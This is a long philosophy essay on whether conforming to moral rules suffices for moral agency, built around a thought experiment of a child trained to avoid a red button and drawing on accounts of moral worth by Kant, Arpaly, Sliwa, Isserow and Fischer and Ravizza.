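# Moral agency and accidental conformity to moral rules: the case of the red-button child

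## The red-button child and the argument it tests

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and whose conduct others can judge by moral standards. Ordinary adults are the standard example, but philosophers disagree about which other beings qualify and what qualifying requires. The case of the red-button child is a thought experiment against the view that any being that does what correct moral rules require is a moral agent. The child's behaviour conforms perfectly to the rules, but for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

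### The case

A young child lives in a house with a red button on a wall. Pressing the button would injure someone, but the child does not know this and nobody tells her. The adults around her train her to keep away from the button. They praise her or give her a treat when she walks past it, and they scold her when she reaches for it, always early enough that she never presses it. After a while she has a settled aversion to the button and leaves it alone without prompting.

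The case is artificial in one respect, because the child never has any other occasion to do wrong. Nobody has a toy she could snatch, asks her a question she could answer with a lie, or needs help she could give. The rule against injuring people is the only one she has a chance to break, and she keeps it. She also keeps every other correct moral rule, but only because she has no opportunity to break any of them.

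No real childhood is like this, but the example only needs to be possible. It challenges the general claim that right behaviour always makes a being a moral agent, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

In a chance variant, nobody trains the child. She dislikes red, and she avoids the button for the same reason that she avoids red socks and tomato soup. She keeps as clean a record as the trained child, but her conduct fits the rule entirely by luck. In the original case, the adults know about the injury and shape her behaviour to prevent it, so from their side the fit is no coincidence.

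Comparing the two versions helps show whether unreliability is the only shortcoming of the child who dislikes red. Her tastes may change, and next year she may love red. Good training can remove most of that unreliability, so if the trained child still falls short of moral agency, it is for some other reason.

(The "big red button" of AI safety is a different thing: it is an emergency switch with which human operators can interrupt an AI system, and Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, discuss its limits.)

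### The terms

A moral precept is a rule about what morality requires, forbids or allows, such as "keep your promises", "do not injure others" or "you may defend yourself". A being conforms to the correct precepts when its behavior matches them, whatever explains the match. Conformity in this sense is very easy to achieve, since even a sleeping man conforms to every moral prohibition.

Conformity here concerns outward conduct only, and some philosophers would require more before calling an act right. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, hold that doing the morally right thing requires motives, means and consequences to align. On their view, the child has produced the right consequence but has not, strictly, done the right thing. The argument does not depend on whether they are right, because one can grant the child everything her behaviour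 could justify and still ask whether that makes her a moral agent.

A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act. Your neighbour's migraine is a reason to turn the music down. The injury at the other end of the wire is a reason not to press the button, and it is also what makes pressing wrong. The term "right-making feature" covers facts that make an act wrong as well as those that make it right. The reason not to press exists whether or not the child knows about it, but she never acts on it.

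The notion of a moral agent is easiest to understand through things that are not moral agents. If a thermostat breaks on a winter night, the household may curse it, but nobody thinks it has wronged them. A thermostat does not act in the philosophical sense. Brey (2014), a philosopher of technology, describes an agent as a being capable of performing actions, and only some of what bodies and devices do counts as action. An infant who pulls her father's hair is a little closer to agency, and a toddler is closer still. Semler (2025) observes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers act but lack moral concepts such as wrongness, so they are agents but not yet moral agents. Brey writes that we expect ordinary adults to have a developed capacity for moral reasoning and judgment and to use it, and that we hold them accountable when they act immorally anyway.

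None of this conflicts with the fact that people scold small children. In the encyclopaedia entry *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) considers a two-year-old. We tell the child that it ought not to kill, and we may even punish it for its wrongs if the punishment does some good, but we do not think it deserves to suffer for them, as we might think a tyrant does. Similarly, adults can scold the red-button child to change what she does without supposing that she is to blame for reaching.

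Philosophers use "moral agent" in different senses. Semler lists several, including a being that we expect to meet moral demands, one that has obligations, one that is answerable to others, and one that acts competently in moral matters. A being can fit some of these descriptions but not others. On Semler's own working definition, which is close to the sense used here, a moral agent can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Some writers on machine ethics prefer much more inclusive criteria, and a few would judge by behaviour alone.

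### The argument

The argument has four steps.

1. An aversion to one object explains the child's conformity. What makes pressing the button wrong has no part in her own reasons for keeping away.
2. A moral agent must be able to recognise moral reasons as a class, and to act on them.
3. Training in one aversion does not give a child that ability.
4. So the child conforms to every correct precept without being a moral agent, and conformity is not sufficient for moral agency.

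The argument depends mostly on the requirement in step 2 to recognise moral reasons "as a class". Moral reasons take many particular forms, such as one person's broken finger, another's lost savings, or a promise made last week. Someone who can recognise them as a class can see what a new case has in common with old ones. On Parthemore and Whitby's account, a moral agent must be able to go from several particular wrongs to the wrongness of the whole class that contains them, and must see the connection between "it is wrong for you to do this to me" and "it is wrong for me to do this to you". They name three signs of this ability. The agent can derive general principles from particular applications and the reverse, she uses this to behave flexibly in new situations, and she shows surprise or frustration when something violates her moral expectations.

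A moral agent does not need a correct moral theory. Semler asks only for some sense of morality and of what falls within it. The political philosopher John Rawls set a similar requirement for citizens, who must be able to understand and apply principles of justice and to act "from (and not merely in accordance with)" them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reads him as requiring a genuine commitment to the principles, beyond predictable conformity, but not a deep philosophical grasp of them. A farmer who has never read a book on ethics can meet that standard by recognizing that he should not play a trick on someone else that he would resent himself.

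Views about responsibility offer a second line of support for step 2. Brink (2007) reports a common claim in both morality and law that we cannot hold someone responsible for wrongdoing unless she could know that the conduct was wrong and regulate her actions by that knowledge. He calls this ability a kind of normative competence. Charles Taliaferro, answering a reader's question about children on the website AskPhilosophers, applies much the same test. He says that a child who cannot put himself in another's position, and so cannot grasp that hitting his sister hurts her, is not a moral agent.

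These writers disagree about much else. Parthemore and Whitby also require a moral agent to be alive and self-conscious, whereas Semler devotes a whole paper to arguing against requiring consciousness. But both sides require a moral agent to be able to use moral concepts across cases, and the red-button argument relies only on that requirement. The best way to resist the conclusion is to attack step 2 by defending a definition of moral agency that leaves this ability out.

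Step 3 is a claim about what the training could have taught her. The adults rewarded one response to one object. They didn't mention anyone's pain, and the child could master the lesson completely without knowing that other people can be hurt. The lesson gave her no basis for working out that she also shouldn't push her brother down the stairs.

There is a small gap between step 3 and the conclusion. The training did not give the child the ability, but she might have picked it up elsewhere. An ordinary five-year-old who has learned to leave a button alone has usually also learned, from siblings and from being hit herself, that hitting hurts, so the conclusion does not hold for her. It holds only if the button lesson is the child's entire moral education and she has not worked out the rest for herself. The example has to stipulate both conditions, and it can, but anyone who applies the argument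 to a real being must check whether they hold.

Given this, steps 2 and 3 together imply that the child is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must have a certain ability and she lacks it. Since she still conforms to every precept, she is a counterexample to the general claim.

Step 1 matters because a defender of good behaviour may object to step 3 that the child has never done wrong, and that a spotless record is the sort of evidence from which we credit people with moral ability. In everyday life this inference is reasonable, since we have little besides conduct to go on when we judge whether our colleagues know right from wrong. But a record is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the ability is needed to explain it, and here the child's aversion explains the whole record. A child who understood and cared about the injury would also have left the button alone, so the records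 alone would give an observer no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. We know that aversion is the true explanation because it is part of the description of the case.

Step 1 refers only to the child's own reasons because, in the trained version, the injury is part of the full history of her behaviour. The adults trained her because of it, so it influences her behaviour through their understanding rather than hers. Conformity is accidental, in the sense that matters here, when the being's own response to what makes the act right does not explain it. On that definition, both children conform accidentally, although only the child who dislikes red was lucky.

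Step 1 should not be taken to show more than this. Suppose an adult guest is told only that she must not touch the red button, and she obliges out of politeness. Like the child, she does not know about the injury, and it plays no part in her reasons. She is still a moral agent. If she were told what the button does, she would see at once that she has a far better reason than politeness to leave it alone. The same information would mean nothing to the red-button child, as the case describes her, because she lacks the ability to treat it as a reason.

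The same distinction applies to the cat in Judith Kerr's *Mog the Forgetful Cat*, who foils a burglary without meaning to and earns everyone's praise. The blog post *What I Learned From* separates two grounds on which many philosophers would call that praise a mistake. Mog is a cat, so she cannot be morally responsible for anything, and she also stopped the burglar by accident, which can happen to anybody. Only the second ground applies to the polite guest, while both apply to the red-button child. Steps 2 and 3 are needed to establish the first ground for the child.

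### What does not follow

The argument is about sufficiency, so it leaves open whether moral agents behave well. Many do not. A man who lies to his business partner breaks a moral rule, and we blame him because we take him to be a moral agent.

The child's behaviour still has value, because it prevents an injury. If the only aim is to protect that person in the short term, training a small child to avoid the button is sensible, and probably more effective than explaining the wiring to her.

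The child also keeps her claims on other people. Haksar distinguishes moral agents from moral recipients, the beings to whom we owe consideration, and notes that for utilitarians every sentient being is a recipient to the extent that it has feelings, whether or not it is an agent. Even though the child has not yet learned what a moral reason is, the adults may not treat her carelessly.

The conclusion in step 4 describes the red-button child at one stage of her life, after one lesson, and she may well learn more. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby define moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility for one's actions and to be held responsible for them. They add that newborn infants lack this capacity but that most can be expected to develop it. If someone later explains to the child what the button does, and she comes to see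 why that matters, she may go on avoiding it exactly as before, and the change in her understanding will not be visible in her record.

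## When right conduct is accidental

In the first step of the argument, an aversion explains why the red-button child keeps the rule against injuring people, and the injury has no part in her own reasons. In that sense she does the right thing by accident. Aristotle comes to this very old idea in *The Nicomachean Ethics* through a puzzle about how people become good. He thinks that we become just by doing just acts, but a man who does just acts would seem to be just already, in the way that a man who writes grammatically would seem to know his grammar.

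Aristotle answers that even in grammar, a correct result is not enough. A man may write something correct "by chance, or at the prompting of another person", but he is a grammarian only when he writes correctly from his own knowledge. If three schoolboys hand in the same correct sentence, a teacher who sees only the sentences cannot tell whether each boy guessed, copied his neighbour or knew the rule.

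Aristotle thinks virtue is more demanding than grammar, because a sentence is good or bad regardless of how it was produced. An act counts as just if a just man would do it, but the person who does it acts justly only if he also knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a formed and stable character. Aristotle says that only the knowledge matters for an art, whereas for virtue it counts for little and the other two conditions count for nearly everything. *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills* finds a claim about value in the same chapter, that skilled work has only a derivative goodness, while acting from virtue adds to the goodness of the outcome and may even be its only source.

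The red-button child only partly knows what she is doing. She knows that she is walking past a button but not that she is sparing someone an injury, so she cannot choose to spare them, whether for its own sake or for any other reason. She comes closest to meeting the condition about character because her aversion is settled, but a settled aversion to one object is much less than a formed character.

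Still, it would be unfair to rest step 1 on these conditions. They describe the conduct of someone who is already virtuous, and many adults who sometimes act decently would fail them too. (Aristotle also thinks that people become just by doing just acts, so the child's lesson might be a beginning.) Step 1 needs only the weaker condition from the comparison with grammar, that the correct result comes from something the agent herself has grasped.

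### Kant's shopkeeper

Most modern discussions start from an example in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

Arpaly (2002) points out in *Moral Worth* that Kant never denies that the shopkeeper does the right thing. But the shopkeeper's honesty lacks moral worth, the credit that an agent deserves for a particular right act. In her own example, two donors give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve the same praise. Non-Kantians can agree with this. Arpaly quotes the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who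 held that the motive makes no difference to the morality of the act but a great difference to our estimate of the person.

Kant calls conformity without the moral motive "only very contingent and precarious" because other motives sometimes produce right acts but often produce wrong ones. Barbara Herman, a leading modern interpreter of Kant, develops this into a requirement that a morally worthy act not be right by luck. She writes that such an act comes from an interest in its rightness, which makes its rightness "the non-accidental effect of the agent's concern". The shopkeeper is interested in profit, so he deals honestly when honesty is profitable, and it is morally a matter of luck that it is profitable where he trades.

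Herman thinks that kind motives have the same weakness. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, retells her example with small changes. You see an artist struggling to lift her painting outside a museum, and you rush over because you like to help. According to Herman, you would have been just as likely to help a struggling art thief. Isserow finds this a little unfair. She would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but it does not follow that she would help the same friend set off a nuclear bomb. Isserow thinks Herman can fairly say only that the desire to help gives us no assurance that you would have left the thief alone.

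Kant's remark combines two complaints about the shopkeeper, that his motive is unreliable and that it has nothing to do with what makes fair pricing right. Arpaly separates them by imagining a world in which some invisible hand makes the profit motive produce right acts every time. The shopkeeper in that world never cheats anybody, but his honesty still seems accidental. She compares him to a reader who picks up Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and gets a very good book, but for a reason that is of no interest to anyone who cares about literature. Singh likewise argues in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* that even extreme reliability would not earn the shopkeeper credit, because credit depends on a connection between his motive and the rightness of the act.

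If Arpaly and Singh are right, the problem with the shopkeeper is that his motive is irrelevant, and making it more reliable would not fix that. This matters for the trained child, whose aversion may be very reliable.

### Three kinds of accident

People call a right act accidental for different reasons, and the two versions of the red-button child do not fit neatly with any one of them.

Some right acts are flukes. Isserow imagines someone who happens to be standing beneath a balcony and breaks another person's fall. People with good motives can also do the right thing by fluke. Singh's example is Dora, who goes to a concert because she believes, on misleading evidence, that the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would be there. When she sees the friend, she realises that she has kept her promise by accident. Dora's motive reflects well on her,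 but she deserves no credit for keeping the promise, because it played no part in her decision to go.

The shopkeeper's honesty is reliable because the same motive produces it every day, but that motive just happens to coincide with duty. Isserow describes a similar case, in which a rescuer saves your life because you owe him money. He meant to rescue you and would have tried hard to do it, but given his aim, it is an accident that he did what was right. An act can therefore be deliberate under one description and accidental under another.

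Other people do right by following someone else's guidance, like Aristotle's writer who takes a prompt, or the schoolboy who copies. Their conduct is as reliable as the person they follow, and the knowledge behind it belongs to that person. They can still earn some credit. Paulina Sliwa, a philosopher who defends a Kantian account of moral worth, discusses Peter, who follows expert advice and gives part of his income to a charity that turns out to make famines worse. In Sliwa's view, Peter earns no credit for giving to that charity, but he can earn it for setting the money aside and for consulting people who should know, because he wants to do right and thinks they can tell him how.

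The child keeps away from the button because she dislikes red, and her taste matches the rule by pure chance. But her motive is steady. She avoids the button for the same reason every day, much as the shopkeeper gives correct change.

The trained child also has a steady motive that coincides with duty. In her case the coincidence has an explanation, because the adults knew about the injury and built her aversion around it. She has therefore borrowed guidance, as Peter has, but in a weaker form. Peter knows that he is relying on other people's judgement and has a reason to rely on it. The child has a bad feeling about the button and isn't deferring to anyone about what is right. The adults' knowledge protects the person at the other end of the wire without the child needing to understand the injury, in roughly the way that a stair gate put up by someone who understands falls protects a toddler.

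### Whose reasons explain the match?

The adults' part in the story raises a serious objection to step 1. They trained the child to avoid this button because pressing it would injure someone. If the wire had run to a blue button, they would have trained her to avoid blue. Her aversion therefore depends on where the danger is, so calling her good conduct accidental seems as odd as calling it an accident that a smoke alarm goes off in a fire.

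Much of this is correct, and knowing about the child's trainers would help predict whether she would press the button. But step 1 is a claim about her own reasons, and her conduct matches the rule because the adults, not she, responded to the injury.

Suppose that the shopkeeper's town has a merchants' guild, whose founders hated to see the poor cheated. They set up inspections and fines so thorough that cheating never pays. The guild deliberately plays the role of Arpaly's invisible hand, and does so with good intentions. The shopkeeper's honesty is now no coincidence, since the founders planned it for the sake of fairness. But he still sets his prices with profit in mind, and he does not acquire the founders' concern for the poor. Treats and scoldings affect the child in the same way that the inspections and fines affect the shopkeeper.

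In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, Podschwadek (2017) similarly holds that a praiseworthy moral agent follows moral rules because she sees value in them. Someone who follows them from fear of punishment, or because the behaviour is hardwired, does not qualify. The child's training starts with something like fear of punishment and leaves her with something like hardwired behaviour.

A defender of the objection can reply that the injury does explain the child's conduct, though indirectly. The injury explains the adults' decision, the decision explains the training, the training explains the aversion, and the aversion explains why she walks past. This is true, but only the adults respond to the injury as a reason. Similarly, in Rostand's play, Cyrano de Bergerac writes the letters that Christian sends to Roxane. Cyrano's gifts explain why the letters are beautiful, so their beauty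 is no accident, but it doesn't show that Christian can write.

On this reply, a child can still deserve credit for kindness she learned from her parents, provided that her own response to the injury is part of the explanation for what she does. A girl whose parents taught her to notice pain, and who keeps her hands off the button because pressing it would hurt somebody, is responding to the injury herself. The reply would prove too much if it denied credit whenever an act's causal history ran through other people's minds. Parents have reasons for bringing up any child to be kind, so no one who had parents would then ever deserve credit.

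Step 1 depends only on the claim about explanation, which the trainer's design does not refute. Readers who still feel that "accidental" is the wrong word for the result of such careful planning can therefore drop the word.

### Rival accounts of non-accidental right action

If the trained child does right only by accident, we should be able to say what doing right non-accidentally requires. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) states the common starting point, that an act has moral worth when it is right and its motive makes its rightness no accident. Philosophers disagree about which motives meet this condition. The main accounts all imply that the red-button child deserves no credit, but for different reasons, and they give different results when her case is changed slightly.

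On Arpaly's account, an agent deserves praise for a right act when she does it for the reasons that make it right, even if she does not believe it is right. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, from Mark Twain's novel, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to do it because he thinks it is right. When his chance comes, he cannot go through with it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy.

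Whether Huck deserves praise depends on what stops him from turning Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads him as a soft-hearted boy who simply can't bear to see a man in chains, and on that reading he does something good by accident. On Arpaly's preferred reading, weeks of talking and travelling with Jim have brought Huck to see him as a person like himself. Huck even apologises to Jim, which the society he grew up in would have thought absurd. On this reading, Huck holds back because Jim is a person, which is also why helping Jim is right, so Huck deserves credit even though he would deny it.

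Markovits (2010) defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. As Singh reports it, her principle is that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it.

The red-button child fails this test because pressing the button is wrong on account of the injury it would cause, and she knows nothing of that injury. Someone might object that she still responds to part of what makes pressing wrong. She avoids this particular button, and whether pressing injures anyone depends partly on which button it is, since pressing the doorbell is harmless.

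An example from Singh blocks this move. Jack, a surgeon out hiking, sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts near the bite to drain the venom, which in the story is the right thing to do. He does not care about doing right or about the stranger's life. He just likes draining venom out of wounds. The cut is right partly because it will drain the venom, but nobody would give Jack moral credit for acting on that fact. A sensible version of the account must therefore count only features that matter morally in themselves, which include the injury but not the identity of the button. The child may not even be acting for a reason. Arpaly says that if some purely atavistic mechanism had moved Huck, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he would not have been acting for reasons at all. A conditioned aversion could well be similar.

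Singh's best counterexample to the account is a woman called Anna, who can either tell a friend a hard truth or spare her feelings with a lie. Anna cares deeply about truth for its own sake and not at all about her friend's feelings. She tells the truth without a second thought, which is on balance the right thing to do, and she does it for the reason that makes it right. Yet if her friend's feelings had mattered more than the truth on this occasion, Anna would not have noticed, so it seems to be luck that she acted rightly. Arpaly can reply that her account also makes praise depend on how deep the agent's moral concern is, and that Anna's concern is one-sided. Anna might then deserve some credit, but less than a friend who had been moved by both considerations. I doubt that this fully removes the impression of luck.

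**Knowing that the act is right.** Kantians such as Herman and Sliwa say that the agent must care about rightness itself, as does Zoë Johnson King, whose dissertation is titled *Trying to Act Rightly*. Arpaly uses the example of an extremist called Ron to show that caring is not enough. Ron believes that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He cares about rightness and is correct that he ought not to kill her, but he is so wrong about why that he seems to have hit on the right act by accident.

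Sliwa's version therefore requires the agent to know that her act is right, as well as to want to do what is right. If she knows that it is right, she could not easily have been mistaken about it, so she does not act rightly by accident.

The red-button child meets neither condition. She has no interest in rightness, and she has learned only that reaching for the button brings a scolding. Suppose instead that the adults had told her pressing it is wrong, without saying why, and that she trusted them and wanted to be good. She would then care about doing right, and if people can learn such things from reliable adults, she would also know that pressing the button is wrong. On Sliwa's two conditions, she would deserve credit for leaving it alone, although she would still have no idea that pressing it could hurt anyone.

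Isserow tests the knowledge condition with the case of John, who sees a child drowning. He is morally required to save her, but he isn't sure of it, because he wonders whether the risk would violate his duties to himself. He believes, with good grounds, that morality somewhat more likely than not requires the rescue, so he jumps in and saves her. John does not know that he is doing the right thing, so on Sliwa's account the rescue has no moral worth. That is a harsh verdict on a man who risked his life to do his duty. Sliwa could try to praise him for smaller acts along the way, as she does with Peter, but it would be strange to praise John for scanning the water and swimming out but not for saving the child.

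Huck is a counterexample to the other condition, since he does not think he is doing right. Singh reports that Johnson King accepts that Huck's acts therefore lack moral worth, on the ground that he just happens to act on considerations that matter morally. John's case is harder for a Kantian to dismiss, because he has exactly the motive Kantians admire.

Alison Hills treats moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, as central. Her account separates the two children most sharply from an ordinary moral adult, because neither child has any idea why pressing the button would be wrong. The child who trusts the adults and wants to be good does not know why either, so strictly requiring understanding would deny her the credit that Sliwa's conditions allow.

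But people often seem to deserve credit with very little understanding. Isserow observes that children do not usually have much moral insight, but that many arguably have enough to deserve moral praise. A four-year-old who brings her own blanket to her crying brother could not explain why comforting people is good, and next week she may bring it to someone who wants to be left alone. It would still be ungenerous to say that she was kind only by accident. A defender of understanding can answer that she has a little of it, since she sees that her brother is sad and that his sadness is a reason to do something. But if so little understanding is enough, the demand for it comes close to Arpaly's, and Huck may satisfy it as well.

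Several philosophers have looked for a position between these accounts. Singh proposes that the agent must act on sufficient moral reasons *as* moral reasons, which combines the features that make the act right with a concern for its rightness. In *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham also rejects both of the main views. He argues that accounts like Arpaly's give credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, and that Kantian accounts are too conservative and fail to generalise.

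Isserow requires that the agent care, for its own sake, about the rightness of the act or about what makes it right, and that she bring the act about competently, which for Isserow means with justified beliefs about what she is doing. That justification can come from compassion as well as from reflection. To show why caring is not enough, Isserow describes Cara, who wants to do her duty, has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, and donates because of a coin flip. Cara cares about the right thing but succeeds by luck, whereas John, who has good grounds for his belief, earns credit for the rescue. The red-button child fails the first requirement, because nothing she cares about has any bearing on why she should leave the button alone.

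Step 1 does not depend on which of these accounts is correct, and that is a strength. Their agreement is not very surprising, though, because they all aim to exclude the shopkeeper, and the case stipulates that the child is at least as far from moral motives as he is. Real children are harder to classify. A child who avoids a button may also trust her parents, want to be good, or have some dim idea that people get hurt.

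### Fragile conformity

One possible explanation of why a right act is accidental is that the agent could easily have acted wrongly. Kant's word "precarious" suggests this explanation. The child's case seems to fit it too, since painting the button blue might be enough to make her press it.

Markovits rejects this way of judging acts. In an example of hers that Isserow retells, a fanatical dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers. If her dog had been in danger at the same time, she would have saved the dog and let the strangers die. This is disturbing, but her dog was not in danger, and she saved the strangers because they needed help. It would be implausible to withhold praise for the rescue because of what she would have done in other circumstances. Doing so would confuse the moral worth of one act with moral virtue, which concerns a person's character as a whole. The dog-lover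 may fall short of virtue and still deserve full credit for the rescue.

Some questions about other circumstances do seem to matter, however. Isserow imagines diving into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It would be silly to deny her praise because she would not have jumped in for a Great Dane, but it seems relevant if she would not have jumped in without an audience. Isserow explains that this matters only for what it suggests about her actual motive. If she would have stayed on the bank without spectators, she was probably after applause when she jumped, and that is the real reason to withhold praise.

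Arpaly gives the agent's dispositions a somewhat larger role. She describes a woman who would go on helping others through a severe depression, another who helps as long as nothing serious is troubling her, and a third who gives to charity one Sunday morning because someone rings and her credit card is near the bed. Arpaly thinks all three act for moral reasons, but that the first deserves the most praise and the third very little, because their concern differs in depth. Isserow thinks this still judges a single act too much by what the agent would do in other circumstances. She makes a related complaint about Sliwa, who discusses Jean, a woman who spares a friend embarrassment by giving her a lift. Sliwa agrees that we should not judge Jean by what she would do in other situations, but also requires knowledge, which Isserow thinks reintroduces a demand for stability.

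These philosophers disagree about how much stability should count, but the examples are enough to show that fragile conformity is not the same as accidental conformity. The dog-lover did not do right by accident, even though her rescue was fragile. The shopkeeper in Arpaly's imagined world is as dependable as anyone could be, but he still does right by accident.

This means that the red-button child's conformity is accidental because the injury plays no part in her reasons. That she might press a blue button is good evidence of this, but it is not what makes her conformity accidental. If the adults renewed the lesson every year until she would sooner leave the house than touch the button, her conduct would be much less fragile than the dog-lover's, but the injury would still play no part in her reasons.

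How someone would act in other circumstances matters more directly when the question is what they are able to do. Semler notes that Arpaly's theory is about the worth of particular acts, not about which beings are moral agents. The dog-lover deserves credit for one rescue because of what moved her that day, but to find out whether a being can recognise moral reasons, we have to ask how it would respond if the reasons were different.

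## From a right act to a moral agent

Under all the main accounts of moral worth, the red-button child earns no credit for leaving the button alone. This does not show that she is not a moral agent. Dora is as much a moral agent as anyone, even though she earned no credit for the promise she kept by accident at the concert. The argument needs a further premise about what the child is able to do, and Step 2 supplies it by requiring a moral agent to be able to recognise moral reasons as a class and act on them.

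### The act and the agent

Credit is given for a single act, but moral agency is a status that a person keeps from one act to the next. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) calls this status resilient. A person doesn't lose it within a few hours unless something drastic happens to her. Dementia, a coma, brain damage and some kinds of brainwashing can end or suspend it, but one lie or one lucky act cannot.

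Gudmunsen uses two cases to show that moral agency depends on having the capacity to respond to moral reasons, whether or not one uses it. A wily man who can respond to moral reasons but always refuses to is still a moral agent. Otherwise, he could escape blame by being thoroughly wicked. In the other case, a woman is still a moral agent even though someone has tied her up or threatened her, so that she cannot act on the moral reasons she sees.

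Conformity to moral rules is not necessary for moral agency, because the wily man breaks every rule he can and is still a moral agent. If the red-button argument works, conformity is not sufficient either.

The child earns no credit because the injury played no part in her reasons. But an injury can fail to move someone for many reasons. She may not have heard about it, or she may have been in a hurry, or she may be unable to treat it as a reason at all. Only the last of these counts against her standing. The full inference therefore runs as follows:

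1. No moral reason moved the child when she left the button alone.
2. With the abilities she has now, no moral reason could have moved her, even if someone had told her about the injury.
3. A being that no moral reason can move is not a moral agent.

The first claim is also true of the polite guest, but the second is not. The first claim doesn't support the second, which comes from the description of the case, where the button lesson is the child's whole moral education. The third claim follows from step 2.

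It is much safer to infer that a being deserves no moral credit because it is not a moral agent than to infer the reverse, since only moral agents can earn moral credit. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reasons in this direction about Huckleberry Finn. She accepts that Huck responds to what makes helping Jim right. But he is a teenager, and she thinks his moral understanding is not yet developed enough for him to be responsible, so she denies that he is praiseworthy. Readers who are sure that Huck deserves praise can instead conclude that Semler demands too much of a responsible agent.

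One reason to accept the third claim is fairness. We expect moral agents to meet moral demands, and Semler points out that it would be unfair to hold a being to demands it lacks the concepts to understand. Another reason is that philosophers with very different theories accept some version of the claim. As Gudmunsen observes, some say that a moral agent must be able to make moral judgements and others that it must have moral feelings, but judgement and feeling are both ways of responding to moral reasons.

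### Being able to respond to a reason

Someone who ignored a reason may still have been able to act on it, but it is not obvious what this ability consists in. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential answer in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises their account as the view that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if it comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, imagine different reasons, and ask what the person would do.

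Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose in accordance with the reasons one recognises. They require much more receptivity than reactivity.

Suppose Sam has promised to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment but stays in bed. To judge whether he is responsible, we vary his reasons for getting up. In one version the appointment is a routine check-up, in another the neighbour will have to wait six months for a new one, and in a third she is having chest pains. If Sam recognises that he has more reason to get up in each version than in the one before, his receptivity to reasons follows a pattern that other people can understand.

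Now suppose Sam thinks a sprained ankle is a good reason to drive someone to hospital, but a broken leg is a good reason only on Tuesdays. He would still recognise some reasons, but the pattern would be unintelligible, and we would doubt that he grasps how reasons compare. Fischer and Ravizza require an intelligible pattern to rule out people like this.

Reactivity is easier to satisfy. Sam may be so lazy that only the chest pains would get him out of bed, although he would admit that a six-month wait was reason enough. For Fischer and Ravizza, one such case shows that the process that kept him in bed can react to a reason for getting up. They think a process that can react to one such reason can react to others, so Sam is responsible for staying in bed. A stricter test, requiring him to act on every sufficient reason, would excuse everyone who is weak-willed, since weakness of will is a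 failure to do what one sees good reason to do. But a test that required only a response to some reason or other would count people as responsible even if only bizarre reasons could stop them. They therefore settle on "moderate" responsiveness.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that their requirement on reactivity is too weak. A man might be so frightened of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run out if his house caught fire. He would react to one reason to leave, but it is hard to believe that he was able to go to the wedding. Step 2 has the same difficulty, because it does not specify how readily a moral agent must be able to act on the reasons it recognises. This does not affect the conclusion about the red-button child, since she already fails at receptivity.

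Her good conduct comes from her aversion. If we keep the aversion and disconnect the wire, she still avoids the button, although pressing it is now harmless. If we move the wire to a blue button, she avoids the red one and may well press the blue. If pressing the red button becomes the only way to free someone from a stuck lift, she still doesn't press it. Facts about who gets hurt make no difference to what she does, though a non-moral incentive, such as a large enough bowl of sweets, might.

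This result does not settle whether the child is a moral agent, because Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to the process behind a particular action. An adult's phobia of red would give the same results, but the adult is still a moral agent because her ordinary deliberation, a different process, responds to other people's injuries. The child's standing therefore depends on whether anything in her responds to moral reasons, and the case stipulates that nothing does.

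Semler also distinguishes two abilities within receptivity. Aleks can walk home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer path on which nobody gets hurt. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, and he must count it against taking the short path. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, someone may know that pain counts against an act, yet often fail to notice pain because he reads faces badly.

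### Three definitions

Philosophers who agree that moral agency depends on abilities disagree about which ones. Christian List (2021, quoted by Gudmunsen) defines a moral agent as one that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Gary Watson, quoted by Semler, describes moral agents as beings that can to a significant extent "act effectively and competently in moral matters". He adds that they govern themselves and are answerable to others, but Semler objects that Watson does not say whether these traits are part of moral agency or only means to moral competence.

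Huck's case shows how the two definitions differ. He mistakenly judges that helping Jim is wrong, but he does the right thing and helps him. On List's definition, Huck is a moral agent because he makes moral judgements and can act on them, though he helps Jim by failing to act on one. On Watson's definition, his sense of what he owes Jim could count as part of his competence, even though he can't put it into a correct judgement. A being with good moral instincts but no moral judgements might come close to meeting Watson's definition but could not meet List's.

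Semler thinks the term "moral agent" covers two types of being. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be morally right or wrong. It must be capable of intentional action and possess moral concepts. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for acting wrongly, which requires it to be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding as well. All responsible moral agents are deontic moral agents, but Semler believes some deontic moral agents are not responsible moral agents.

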